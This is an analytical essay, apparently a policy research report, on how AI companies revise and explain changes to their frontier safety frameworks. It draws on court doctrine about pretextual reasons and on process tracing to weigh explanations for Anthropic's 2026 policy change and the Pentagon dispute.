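Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own language model, did the first coding and all the independent re-coding. No human other than Zhu coded the commitments independently. Zhu also wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes.

After three re-runs disagreed with some of the codes, Zhu re-examined 249 of the 710 commitments and had fresh copies of the model code them again. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because changes that Zhu had coded as silent were recoded as partially announced. The 30% figure therefore depends on how vague a hint can be and still count as a partial announcement.

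Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. They agreed much less about whether the company had announced the changes, with alphas of 0.59 and 0.60. Nearly all of that disagreement was over whether a change had been announced or only partially announced.

The finding about direction also depends on where that line is drawn. If only wholly silent changes count, the rates are 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were less likely to make clear what a weakening did. The difference under the strict count appears in seven of the eight revisions, though OpenAI's contains only two strengthenings. If each revision were equally likely to lean either way,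 at least seven of the eight would lean the same way about 7% of the time.

Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, which doesn't explain why unflattering changes would be less visible than others. But Zhu declines to infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. It is also unclear whether 64% is high, because nobody has calculated the rate for comparable documents, such as airline safety manuals.

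### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. One of them concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published that September, a model reaches it if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

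The most obvious edit removes the number. Under the old wording, an outsider with evidence that research was moving two and a half times as fast as in 2020–2024 could argue that a model had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, the company can reply that this is not "substantial". It can also choose the baseline, and the same pace looks less dramatic compared with recent years, which were already fast. The third edit, which is easy to miss, deletes "can or" and so excludes a model that could speed up research but that nobody had yet used to do so.

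"2x" was the only indication of how much acceleration the company had in mind, although a defender could call it just an example, which Zhu's own codebook usually treats as immaterial. Deleting "can or" changes the trigger regardless of the number.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous measures. Zhu coded the change as partially announced because the announcement mentioned the definitions but not the loosening. "Sharpened" may be accurate, since it can mean "narrowed", and a threshold that only actual use can trigger is narrower. But the announcement did not mention that the company had removed a figure.

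Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the new wording. Its changelog lists six items, but comparing the text with version 3.0 reveals another edit. In version 3.0 the company said it would update the framework at least once a year, while in version 3.1 it promises only to review it that often, which may lead to no update. The change may have an innocent explanation, since the European Union's Code of Practice also asks for a yearly assessment.

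*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, covers much the same changes as the changelog but does not mention this one. Perhaps the researcher thought it trivial. The commentary is mostly favourable. It also shows how few reasons the changelog gives, since the researcher writes that the company merged two categories of risk "presumably because" they involve similar threats and need similar safeguards.

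### A promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Writing the next rule in advance prevents a company from tailoring it to a model it is already waiting to release.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy still did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Since an October 2024 revision, the levels had stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and the company did not have to define future levels in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time,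 saying that the board has to approve changes.

After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model was getting close to a threshold, and that the policy did not describe these in detail. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 survey on the forum LessWrong, noted that the ASL-4 safeguards were undefined as well. Anthropic had therefore done part of what it promised, and whether it broke the promise depends on how much the word "define" covered.

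Obsolete also had to clarify its own account. Anthropic's main version history did not flag the dropped promise, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it, so the change was public and easy to miss. Zhu's measure gives a redlined revision a silent rate of zero, which means a company can get a perfect score even if most readers never learn of an edit. A redline also leaves readers to work out which edits matter. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, Anthropic's redline marked all five material changes, but nothing the company published stated the direction of two of them.

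The October 2024 revision also changed Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause or delay its models whenever its safety procedures fell behind its ability to build them. Under the new text, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in an account of about 4,700 words.

The spokesperson's reply explains how the promise about ASL-4 ceased to apply, but not why Anthropic no longer wanted to write the next level's tests in advance. The staff may have found it too hard to design tests for models that did not exist, or the executives may have feared that unfinished tests would delay a release. If Anthropic dropped the promise in October 2024, as the reply suggests, it did not do so at the last minute to clear the way for a model that it launched seven months later, but it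 could still have foreseen such a delay.

### What a policy allows

Comparing versions shows how a commitment changed, but not how much it required in the first place. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, studied what the framework requires using *affordance analysis*, which examines what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for a particular person. In their version, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. For example, a low fence discourages people from crossing a garden, while a locked gate refuses them entry. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

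They first compared OpenAI's April 2025 framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then took the clauses about the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, and classified what each clause did for each of these decision-makers. One clause lets the leadership decide without the advisory group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They concluded that this clause allows the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations and gives the group no power to stop him. They classed another clause, which lets the board reverse a decision, as a request because nothing forces the board to act.

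One analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it prioritizes evaluating three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself), gives low priority to most of the 24 risk categories and requires no evaluations. The analysis also found that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

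The headline finding follows largely from the definitions. One reason Coggins and colleagues give for it is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which would be equally true of the strictest possible policy. The finding about "medium" capabilities is also overstated. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", explaining that those levels had played no part in its safety work. This leaves models at those levels unrestricted, which is closer to allowing their release than to encouraging it.

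The paper has other weaknesses. Its methods section doesn't describe a second person classifying the clauses independently. The paper also treats Sam Altman as a current leader of the board's safety committee, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, although he left it that September. And a policy's force depends partly on circumstances outside the text, which Coggins and colleagues say they did not study systematically. For example, California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework, so a sentence that was not binding in April 2025 may now bind the company.

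Policymakers can include the same permission for different reasons. For example, a board might let the chief executive override its advisers as a careful provision for emergencies or as a careless convenience. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks, but they allow that so much discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty.

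A policy's exceptions reveal more about the reasons behind it than its permissions do. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The clause, which OpenAI listed openly in its changelog, identifies a fact that would change what the company does, so it is good evidence that OpenAI as a group accepted competition as a relevant consideration. The text does not show which executives wanted the clause or whether the framework would have passed without it.

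### Legal duties to explain a revision

Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the European Code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that neither the law nor the Code requires a list of every changed commitment.

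The Californian word "justification" is apt because a justification need not have influenced anyone's decision. A company can satisfy the duty with an excellent argument that somebody thought of after the vote. The European "why" comes closer to meaning the cause of the change, but a committee whose five members had split 2–2–1 over their reasons would have no single answer.

Reasons written for such purposes can be very general. In the March 2026 changelog of its separate compliance document, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That description would fit almost any change, whether it tightened or loosened the tiers. Readers also could not check it against the old tiers, because Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions by the time Zhu looked for them.

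Microsoft gave a more specific reason in its 2026 changelog, which lists "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. The new interval probably comes from the European Code. But discussions every six months would already satisfy a requirement to hold them at least every twelve, so the obligation alone cannot explain why Microsoft halved the frequency. The stated reason may still be true, but a reader of the changelog would not learn that the discussions had become less frequent.

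Zhu found no sign that accounts became more complete after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. With so few revisions, by different companies, the comparison cannot show whether the law had an effect. The rate also measures only whether companies identified their changes. Testing whether they gave their real reasons would require comparing the published justifications with internal records.

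A duty to give reasons could still do some good. Executives who must publish a justification may abandon a change they cannot defend, and a dated reason gives outsiders something to compare with the company's later conduct. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but developers can comply most safely by giving reasons too vague to be false.

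Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a policy and its direction. Anyone with both versions could check the list, whereas checking the reason for a change takes evidence from inside the company. Zhu acknowledges that companies could bury the important edits among trivial ones.

### From an edit to a motive

Zhu's figures suggest that a company's silence about a change is only weak evidence that the change weakened its policy. In the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed, 187 of the 241 changes to existing commitments, or 78%, were weakenings. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless the company clearly announced it, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Learning that a change was silent therefore raises the probability that it was a weakening from 78% to 82%. This concerns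 only the direction of the change. To infer concealment, an observer would also need to know how often honest changelog writers omit such changes.

The wording of an edit can rule out some explanations for it. If Google DeepMind had removed "2x" because doubling the pace of research seemed too high a bar, we would expect a lower number in its place. There is none, so that explanation is unlikely. Other explanations remain possible. The researchers may have found that nobody could measure AI progress well enough to apply a factor of two. The executives may have expected their own models to reach that pace soon. The lawyers may have disliked a figure that a regulator could check, since California's governor signed SB 53 the same month version 3.0 appeared. All three would have produced the same sentence, and different people could have approved it for different reasons. To tell these explanations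 apart, an observer would need the drafts and the comments on them.

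## How courts test an official reason

Outside readers of a safety framework rarely see its drafts or the comments on them, but a court can order an organisation to hand over both. American judges have therefore had to work out what such evidence proves about a group's reasons, mostly in cases about legislatures, town councils, school boards and government agencies. Judges and scholars disagree about whether a legislature has reasons as a group.

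### Whether a legislature can have an intention

In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse. Congress had made this a crime the year before, and O'Brien argued that it had done so to silence opponents of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to strike down the law on that ground. Only three members of Congress had discussed the measure in debate, and Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that one legislator's reason for giving a speech may not be the reason scores of others voted for the law. He added that Congress could pass the same law again after a "wiser" speech. Warren accepted that judges consult such speeches to interpret an unclear law, but he thought the risk of misreading Congress was too high when deciding whether to void one.

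The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle went further in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), calling legislative intent an oxymoron. He argued that a majority's choice can depend on the order of the votes. Suppose three legislators rank a strong safety law, a weak one and no law:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Weak | None |
| B | Weak | None | Strong |
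| C | None | Strong | Weak |

The strong law beats the weak one two to one, the weak one beats having no law, and having no law beats the strong one. If the chair first puts the strong law against the weak one and then the winner against no law, the legislature passes nothing. If the chair starts with the weak law against no law, the strong law passes. Either result wins a majority in the final vote, so neither can simply be what "the majority wanted".

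In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), Richard Ekins argues that a legislature can have an intention that is not the sum of its members' wishes. Legislators share a plan to make law by a certain procedure, and each knows that if a bill passes, the legislature will have adopted the proposal in it. The legislature intends to change the law in that way, for the ends that the proposal makes clear. Someone who votes for the bill to please a donor, or even votes against it, can still accept that the legislature has made this decision.

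This answers Shepsle's objection about what a legislature meant to enact, but it doesn't resolve Warren's doubt about what motivated the members. The intention Ekins describes resembles a group reason, and it is only as specific as the proposal before the members.

### Finding one ground among several

Judges often agree on a result for different reasons, and lower courts then have to decide which reason to follow. *Marks v. United States* (1977) requires them to follow the narrowest ground among the judges who supported the result.

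The Supreme Court applied this rule to *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, its 1966 decision on the novel *Fanny Hill*. Six of the nine justices had voted to overturn a finding that the book was obscene. Three of the six thought the government could ban a book only if, among other things, it was utterly without social value. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government could never ban a book for obscenity. Potter Stewart would have allowed bans only on hard-core pornography.

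The first of these views is narrower than Black and Douglas's, because they would protect every book it protects. A later book with a little social value would therefore have had at least five votes for protection. If an otherwise obscene book had no social value, the three justices who held the first view would have joined the three dissenters in allowing a ban. The narrow ground correctly predicts both outcomes, although only three justices held it and Black and Douglas rejected it. The *Marks* rule thus supplies something that works like a group reason where the group never accepted one, but it does not recover the reasons the majority acted on.

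The rule fails when no ground is a narrower version of another. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), five justices voted to send back rulings that federal law protected four wetlands in Michigan. Four thought the law covered a wetland only if it had a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. Anthony Kennedy, the fifth, asked whether the wetland significantly affected navigable waters downstream. A wetland joined to a river by a trickle might pass the first test and fail Kennedy's, while a large marsh behind an earth bank might fail the first and pass his.

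Neither test was narrower than the other. Some appeals courts applied Kennedy's test, while others treated a wetland as covered if it passed either one. They remained divided until a majority of the Supreme Court adopted a version of the surface-connection test in 2023. The same problem arises with the three executives at the invented company, since none of their reasons is a narrower version of another.

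### Circumstantial evidence and the same decision

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), a developer wanted to build racially integrated, low-cost housing in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were black. The village board voted 6–1 against rezoning the land, and the developer alleged racial discrimination. The Supreme Court listed the kinds of evidence that could show such a purpose:

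- *Effect.* The decision may fall more heavily on one race than another.
- *History.* The body may have taken earlier decisions for discriminatory purposes.
- *Sequence of events.* A town might suddenly change its zoning on learning of plans for integrated housing.
- *Departures from procedure.* Officials may skip or reorder their usual steps.
- *Departures in substance.* The considerations they usually treat as important may favour the opposite decision.
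- *Records and statements.* These include minutes, reports and what members said at the time. In extraordinary cases members might have to testify, though legal privilege often prevents it.

The village won even though its refusal fell more heavily on minorities, because it had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedure, even adding hearings. The Court thus treated the unequal effect as limited evidence of the village's motive, just as a company's gain from a policy is limited evidence of why the company adopted it.

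Under *Arlington Heights*, courts look for an operative reason, one that actually influenced the decision. The developer had to show that race was "a motivating factor", not the only or main one, because the Court recognised that public bodies rarely act from a single concern. The Court did not say how many of the six trustees had to share the motive.

On the same day, in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, the Court asked whether a school board would have made the same decision without considering a teacher's protected speech. The board had declined to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio. It cited his obscene gestures at pupils and his phone call to a radio station about a school memo on teachers' dress. Only the call was constitutionally protected.

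The Court held that Doyle first had to show that the call was a substantial or motivating factor. The board could then win by showing that, more probably than not, it would have dropped him without the call. Without that defense, a teacher about to lose his job for good cause could protect himself by phoning a radio station. When the case went back, the lower courts found that the board would have dropped him anyway.

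At the second step of *Mt. Healthy*, a court decides whether a reason was necessary to the board's decision. The answer depends on the voting rule as well as the members' motives. The Court placed the burden of proof on the board, which has better access than Doyle to evidence of what it would have done without that reason.

A demand that does nothing for the stated purpose can help show whether that purpose was the real reason. In 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts considered the government's claim that it would have ended Harvard's research grants to oppose antisemitism, whatever views the university expressed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government's Cancelling Harvard Contracts Violated First Amendment, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that she rejected the claim, pointing first to the conditions in the government's letter, including auditing the student body for "viewpoint diversity" and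 hiring new faculty to provide it. Like the scrubber requirement that protected eastern coal, those demands fit an unstated purpose better than the official one.

### Holding an agency to the reason it gave

Courts ask less of Congress than of a government agency. When someone challenges an economic law as irrational, judges will generally uphold it if they can think of any reasonable basis for it (a justification, in the terms used here), even if that basis motivated no legislator.

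Under the *Chenery* rule, from *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), an agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had barred a utility's managers from converting shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation, citing established court rulings on the duties of managers. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers also relied on the agency's experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not consider this because the SEC had not based its order on it.

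The agency reconsidered, reached the same result and this time cited its experience. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order. Under the *Chenery* rule, courts therefore hold an agency to its stated rationale without asking whether that rationale was necessary, or even whether any official privately cared about it. Government lawyers cannot win a case with an argument that nobody at the agency had adopted, but the agency can go back and adopt it.

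### The census question

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered whether an official had acted for the reason he gave. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone whether they were US citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The department had sent such a request in December 2017.

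States and campaign groups sued, fearing that immigrant households would not return the form. In June 2018 Ross issued a second memo, which said that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office in early 2017, and that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. The government later handed over thousands more pages. The Supreme Court pieced together this sequence:

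1. Ross arrived in office determined to restore the question and told his staff to make it happen. In May 2017 he complained by email that nobody had acted on his "months old request".
2. His policy director looked for another agency to ask for the data. He tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.
3. When both declined, he had staff look into whether Ross could add the question without a request.
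4. Ross contacted the Attorney General, and the Justice Department's civil rights officials then agreed to ask for the question. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter.
5. After sending it, the Justice Department refused to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Chief Justice John Roberts considered whether the policy was justified separately from whether the stated reason was the real one, two questions that people often confuse. One 5–4 majority held that Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask about citizenship on the evidence before him. A different 5–4 majority held that the voting-rights rationale "seems to have been contrived". In other words, it was a *pretext*, a stated rationale offered in place of the reason that produced the decision.

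Roberts wrote that officials may properly come into office with policy ideas, as Ross had, seek support from other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. Nor may a court reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. But the evidence did not fit the only reason Ross had given. His department had chosen the policy first and then looked for another agency to request it. An official who wanted voting-rights data would probably have started with the people who enforce voting rights, and if their department had needed the data, it would probably have attended a meeting about how to get it.

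Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He wrote that a judge inclined to distrust the administration could pin these facts to a corkboard and join them with string. He had a point about the method, since someone who has settled on a conclusion can find suspicious steps in most long decision processes. But Roberts relied on events that would have been surprising if the official account were true, which is a better test than whether events fit a suspicion.

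The Court never established why Ross wanted the citizenship question. It had earlier blocked an order for him to testify. Shortly before the ruling, the challengers produced files from Thomas Hofeller, a Republican strategist who had concluded in 2015 that drawing electoral districts from citizenship data would favour Republicans and non-Hispanic whites. The Court did not rely on the files. It could send the decision back for a better explanation without identifying the real motive, and in July the administration dropped the question.

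### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth made the formal designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two actions in separate courts.

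In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the census case to examine whether the government's official reasons were pretextual. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday, but the four-page memo giving its factual basis was dated the following Monday. Nobody in the government had documented such a concern during years of working with Anthropic. Officials had also skipped legally required steps, including a proper account of milder measures. Their explanation then changed. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation, but in his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk of future updates. Michael had also emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that the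 two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin found this hard to reconcile with his claim that the company was hostile and an unacceptable threat. She concluded that the official reasons appeared pretextual and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

Lin also applied the *Mt. Healthy* test. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. She replied that the government had to prove it would have acted the same way, not just that it could have. The same restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public.

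The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The measures came one day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused the terms, but also on the day Hegseth's deadline for accepting them expired, so the timing fits either motive. In his memo, Michael likewise attributed the increased risk to both Anthropic's contract demands and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both probably influenced the decision. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence that security was not the only reason, because banning a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic does little to protect military software.

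In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This case involved a broader law than the one before Lin. It covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the law before Lin requires "an adversary", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter because the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

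Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Two courts therefore reached different conclusions about what the same officials did in the same week. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which are harder to defend on security grounds. But a finding that a fear was reasonable concerns justification, and officials can act out of anger even when they have a reasonable fear to cite.

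Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

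### What carries over to private companies

Courts test private companies' stated reasons in employment cases. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a manufacturer said it had fired a 57-year-old supervisor for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager had made insulting remarks about his age. The Supreme Court held that a jury could infer age discrimination partly from the company's false explanation. It had held in 1993 that jurors who disbelieve an employer need not accept the employee's theory, since the employer may be hiding something else. Similarly, showing that a company gave a false reason for a safety policy would not show that its real reason was profit.

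Several kinds of evidence from *Arlington Heights* are available without a lawsuit. Suppose the invented company had never waited for outside testers, and its executives voted to withhold the model the day after a publisher threatened to sue. Anyone who followed the company could notice the change from its usual practice and the timing of the vote, and both would be evidence for the general counsel's reason. Frontier safety frameworks help because they describe the normal procedure, but an outsider needs to see several past decisions to know whether the company usually follows it.

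No rule like *Chenery* binds a company that explains a policy to the public, so it can give one reason in its announcement and another in an interview a year later. An observer can still keep the dated versions and treat a change as evidence, as Lin did. The change is stronger evidence when the company drops a claim that somebody has disproved than when it may only be adding detail to its first explanation.

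The larger difference is that courts can compel evidence. Before the lawsuits, an outsider studying the census question would have seen Ross's announcement and a genuine Justice Department letter that agreed with it. Evidence contradicting the official reason emerged only in a later memo and in internal emails that the government produced during the litigation. Consistent public documents are therefore weak evidence that a company's reason is sincere. Outsiders sometimes get documents from other people's lawsuits, as they have from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, but they don't choose which decisions those documents cover.

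Courts also have to decide who wins, so they use burdens of proof to settle doubtful cases. If the evidence in a case like Doyle's left a 45% chance that the board would have dropped him anyway, the board would lose, because it would have to show that this was more likely than not. Outside observers don't have to reach a verdict, so they can keep the 45% estimate and revise it when another document appears.

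## Weighing rival explanations of two decisions made in 2026

Political scientists use *process tracing* to study a single case closely. They follow a decision step by step and ask how surprising each step would be if a given explanation were true. An observer can use the same method to revise the probability of an explanation as evidence appears. Two decisions that AI companies made in 2026 suit this method because journalists covered both at the time and people inside the companies explained them. In February, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In September, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch.

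### Multiplying the odds

The calculation is easiest with odds instead of percentages. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The observer states an explanation and its rival, estimates the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, and applies Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again.

Suppose an observer of the invented company thinks there is a 50% chance that the general counsel voted out of fear of a lawsuit. Few people put such a reason in an email, so the chance of finding an email that does might be 20% if that was her reason and 1% if it wasn't. Finding the email multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 95%. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to 45%. Process tracers call evidence of this kind a *smoking gun*.

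A *hoop test* is a test that an explanation will almost certainly pass if it is true. If the general counsel feared a lawsuit, the chance that she knew about the publishers' threat before the vote is, say, 95%. If she didn't fear one, the chance might still be 50%. Learning that she knew raises the probability that she feared a lawsuit from 50% to only 66%, but learning that she didn't know lowers it to 9%.

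The rule works only for rival explanations that exclude one another, and reasons often don't. A company can act from both fear and greed. One way round this is to ask separately whether each reason was necessary for the decision. Each reason then has its own probability, and the probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (OPB, 2026) and *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) both reported on 27 February 2026 that Dario Amodei had rejected the Pentagon's terms. They share whole sentences because both outlets carried Associated Press text. If one such report has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises an observer's probability for an explanation from 50% to 80%. An observer who counted the two copies separately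 would reach 94% without having learned anything more.

### What Anthropic changed and the reasons it gave

In its old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the policy institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the company kept all the protections it already had in place. It turned stronger ones, such as security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

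In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company's evidence made a weak case for action by others. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, put the last point more bluntly to TIME magazine, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research.

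Williams and Freund list another justification that the announcement leaves out. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made this argument in a personal account he published the same day. He wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

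Karnofsky has a stake in how people see Anthropic, because he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But this part of his account is awkward for the company, since it may make readers wonder about its earlier safety assessments. People seldom volunteer a damaging detail that is false, so this part is better evidence of his reasons than the more flattering parts.

His argument also explains why Anthropic dropped the commitment instead of relying on the policy's escape clause, which the argument about pausing does not explain on its own. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. A company worried only about careless rivals pulling ahead could have kept the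 commitment and relied on this clause. Williams and Freund point out that using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. If Anthropic's aim was to stop such pressure on risk assessments, it had to drop the commitment.

The escape clause did not cover a close race in which Anthropic might reach a threshold first. In the critical blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observes that the company is now willing to reach one first unless others commit to holding back. The argument about rivals can explain that part of the change if leaders thought even a short pause would make them lose their place. So both stated arguments may have been necessary, for different parts of the revision.

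### Whether staff had called the old policy binding

Critics objected more to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old policy than to the new one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. thezvi also reproduces a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic for saying that the conditions for a pause were unclear, quoting the commitment to pause in the 2023 text.

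After the change, Hubinger replied that he had only said the policy showed clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that the comment was a poor example, but conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the policy's text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had consistently described the policy as looser.

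Nobody can check Habryka's private conversations. Hubinger's comment is on record, though people disagree about what it meant. Thomas's concession is the best evidence, because it embarrasses him and his employer. Together, the three sources make it very likely that many employees described the policy as binding. It is less clear whether those employees thought Anthropic could not revise it, since the text had always allowed revisions. Outsiders certainly took it as a promise. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West described a policy under which Anthropic "would stop building" models it could not control.

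The dispute is better evidence of why Anthropic had kept the commitment than of why it dropped it. When asked whether the company had used the policy to recruit people who cared about safety, Thomas said it had "definitely played some role". This fits the view that a firm is a coalition held together partly by promises about policy. But it doesn't show that the leaders stopped needing those supporters in 2026. Even some critics thought the old policy had to be abandoned. Habryka called it obviously unworkable and said that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

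### The Pentagon's ultimatum

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. According to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), an index entry for the TIME article, TIME posted its story about the safety policy at 3:00 that afternoon. PBS posted the AP's report on the ultimatum six minutes later.

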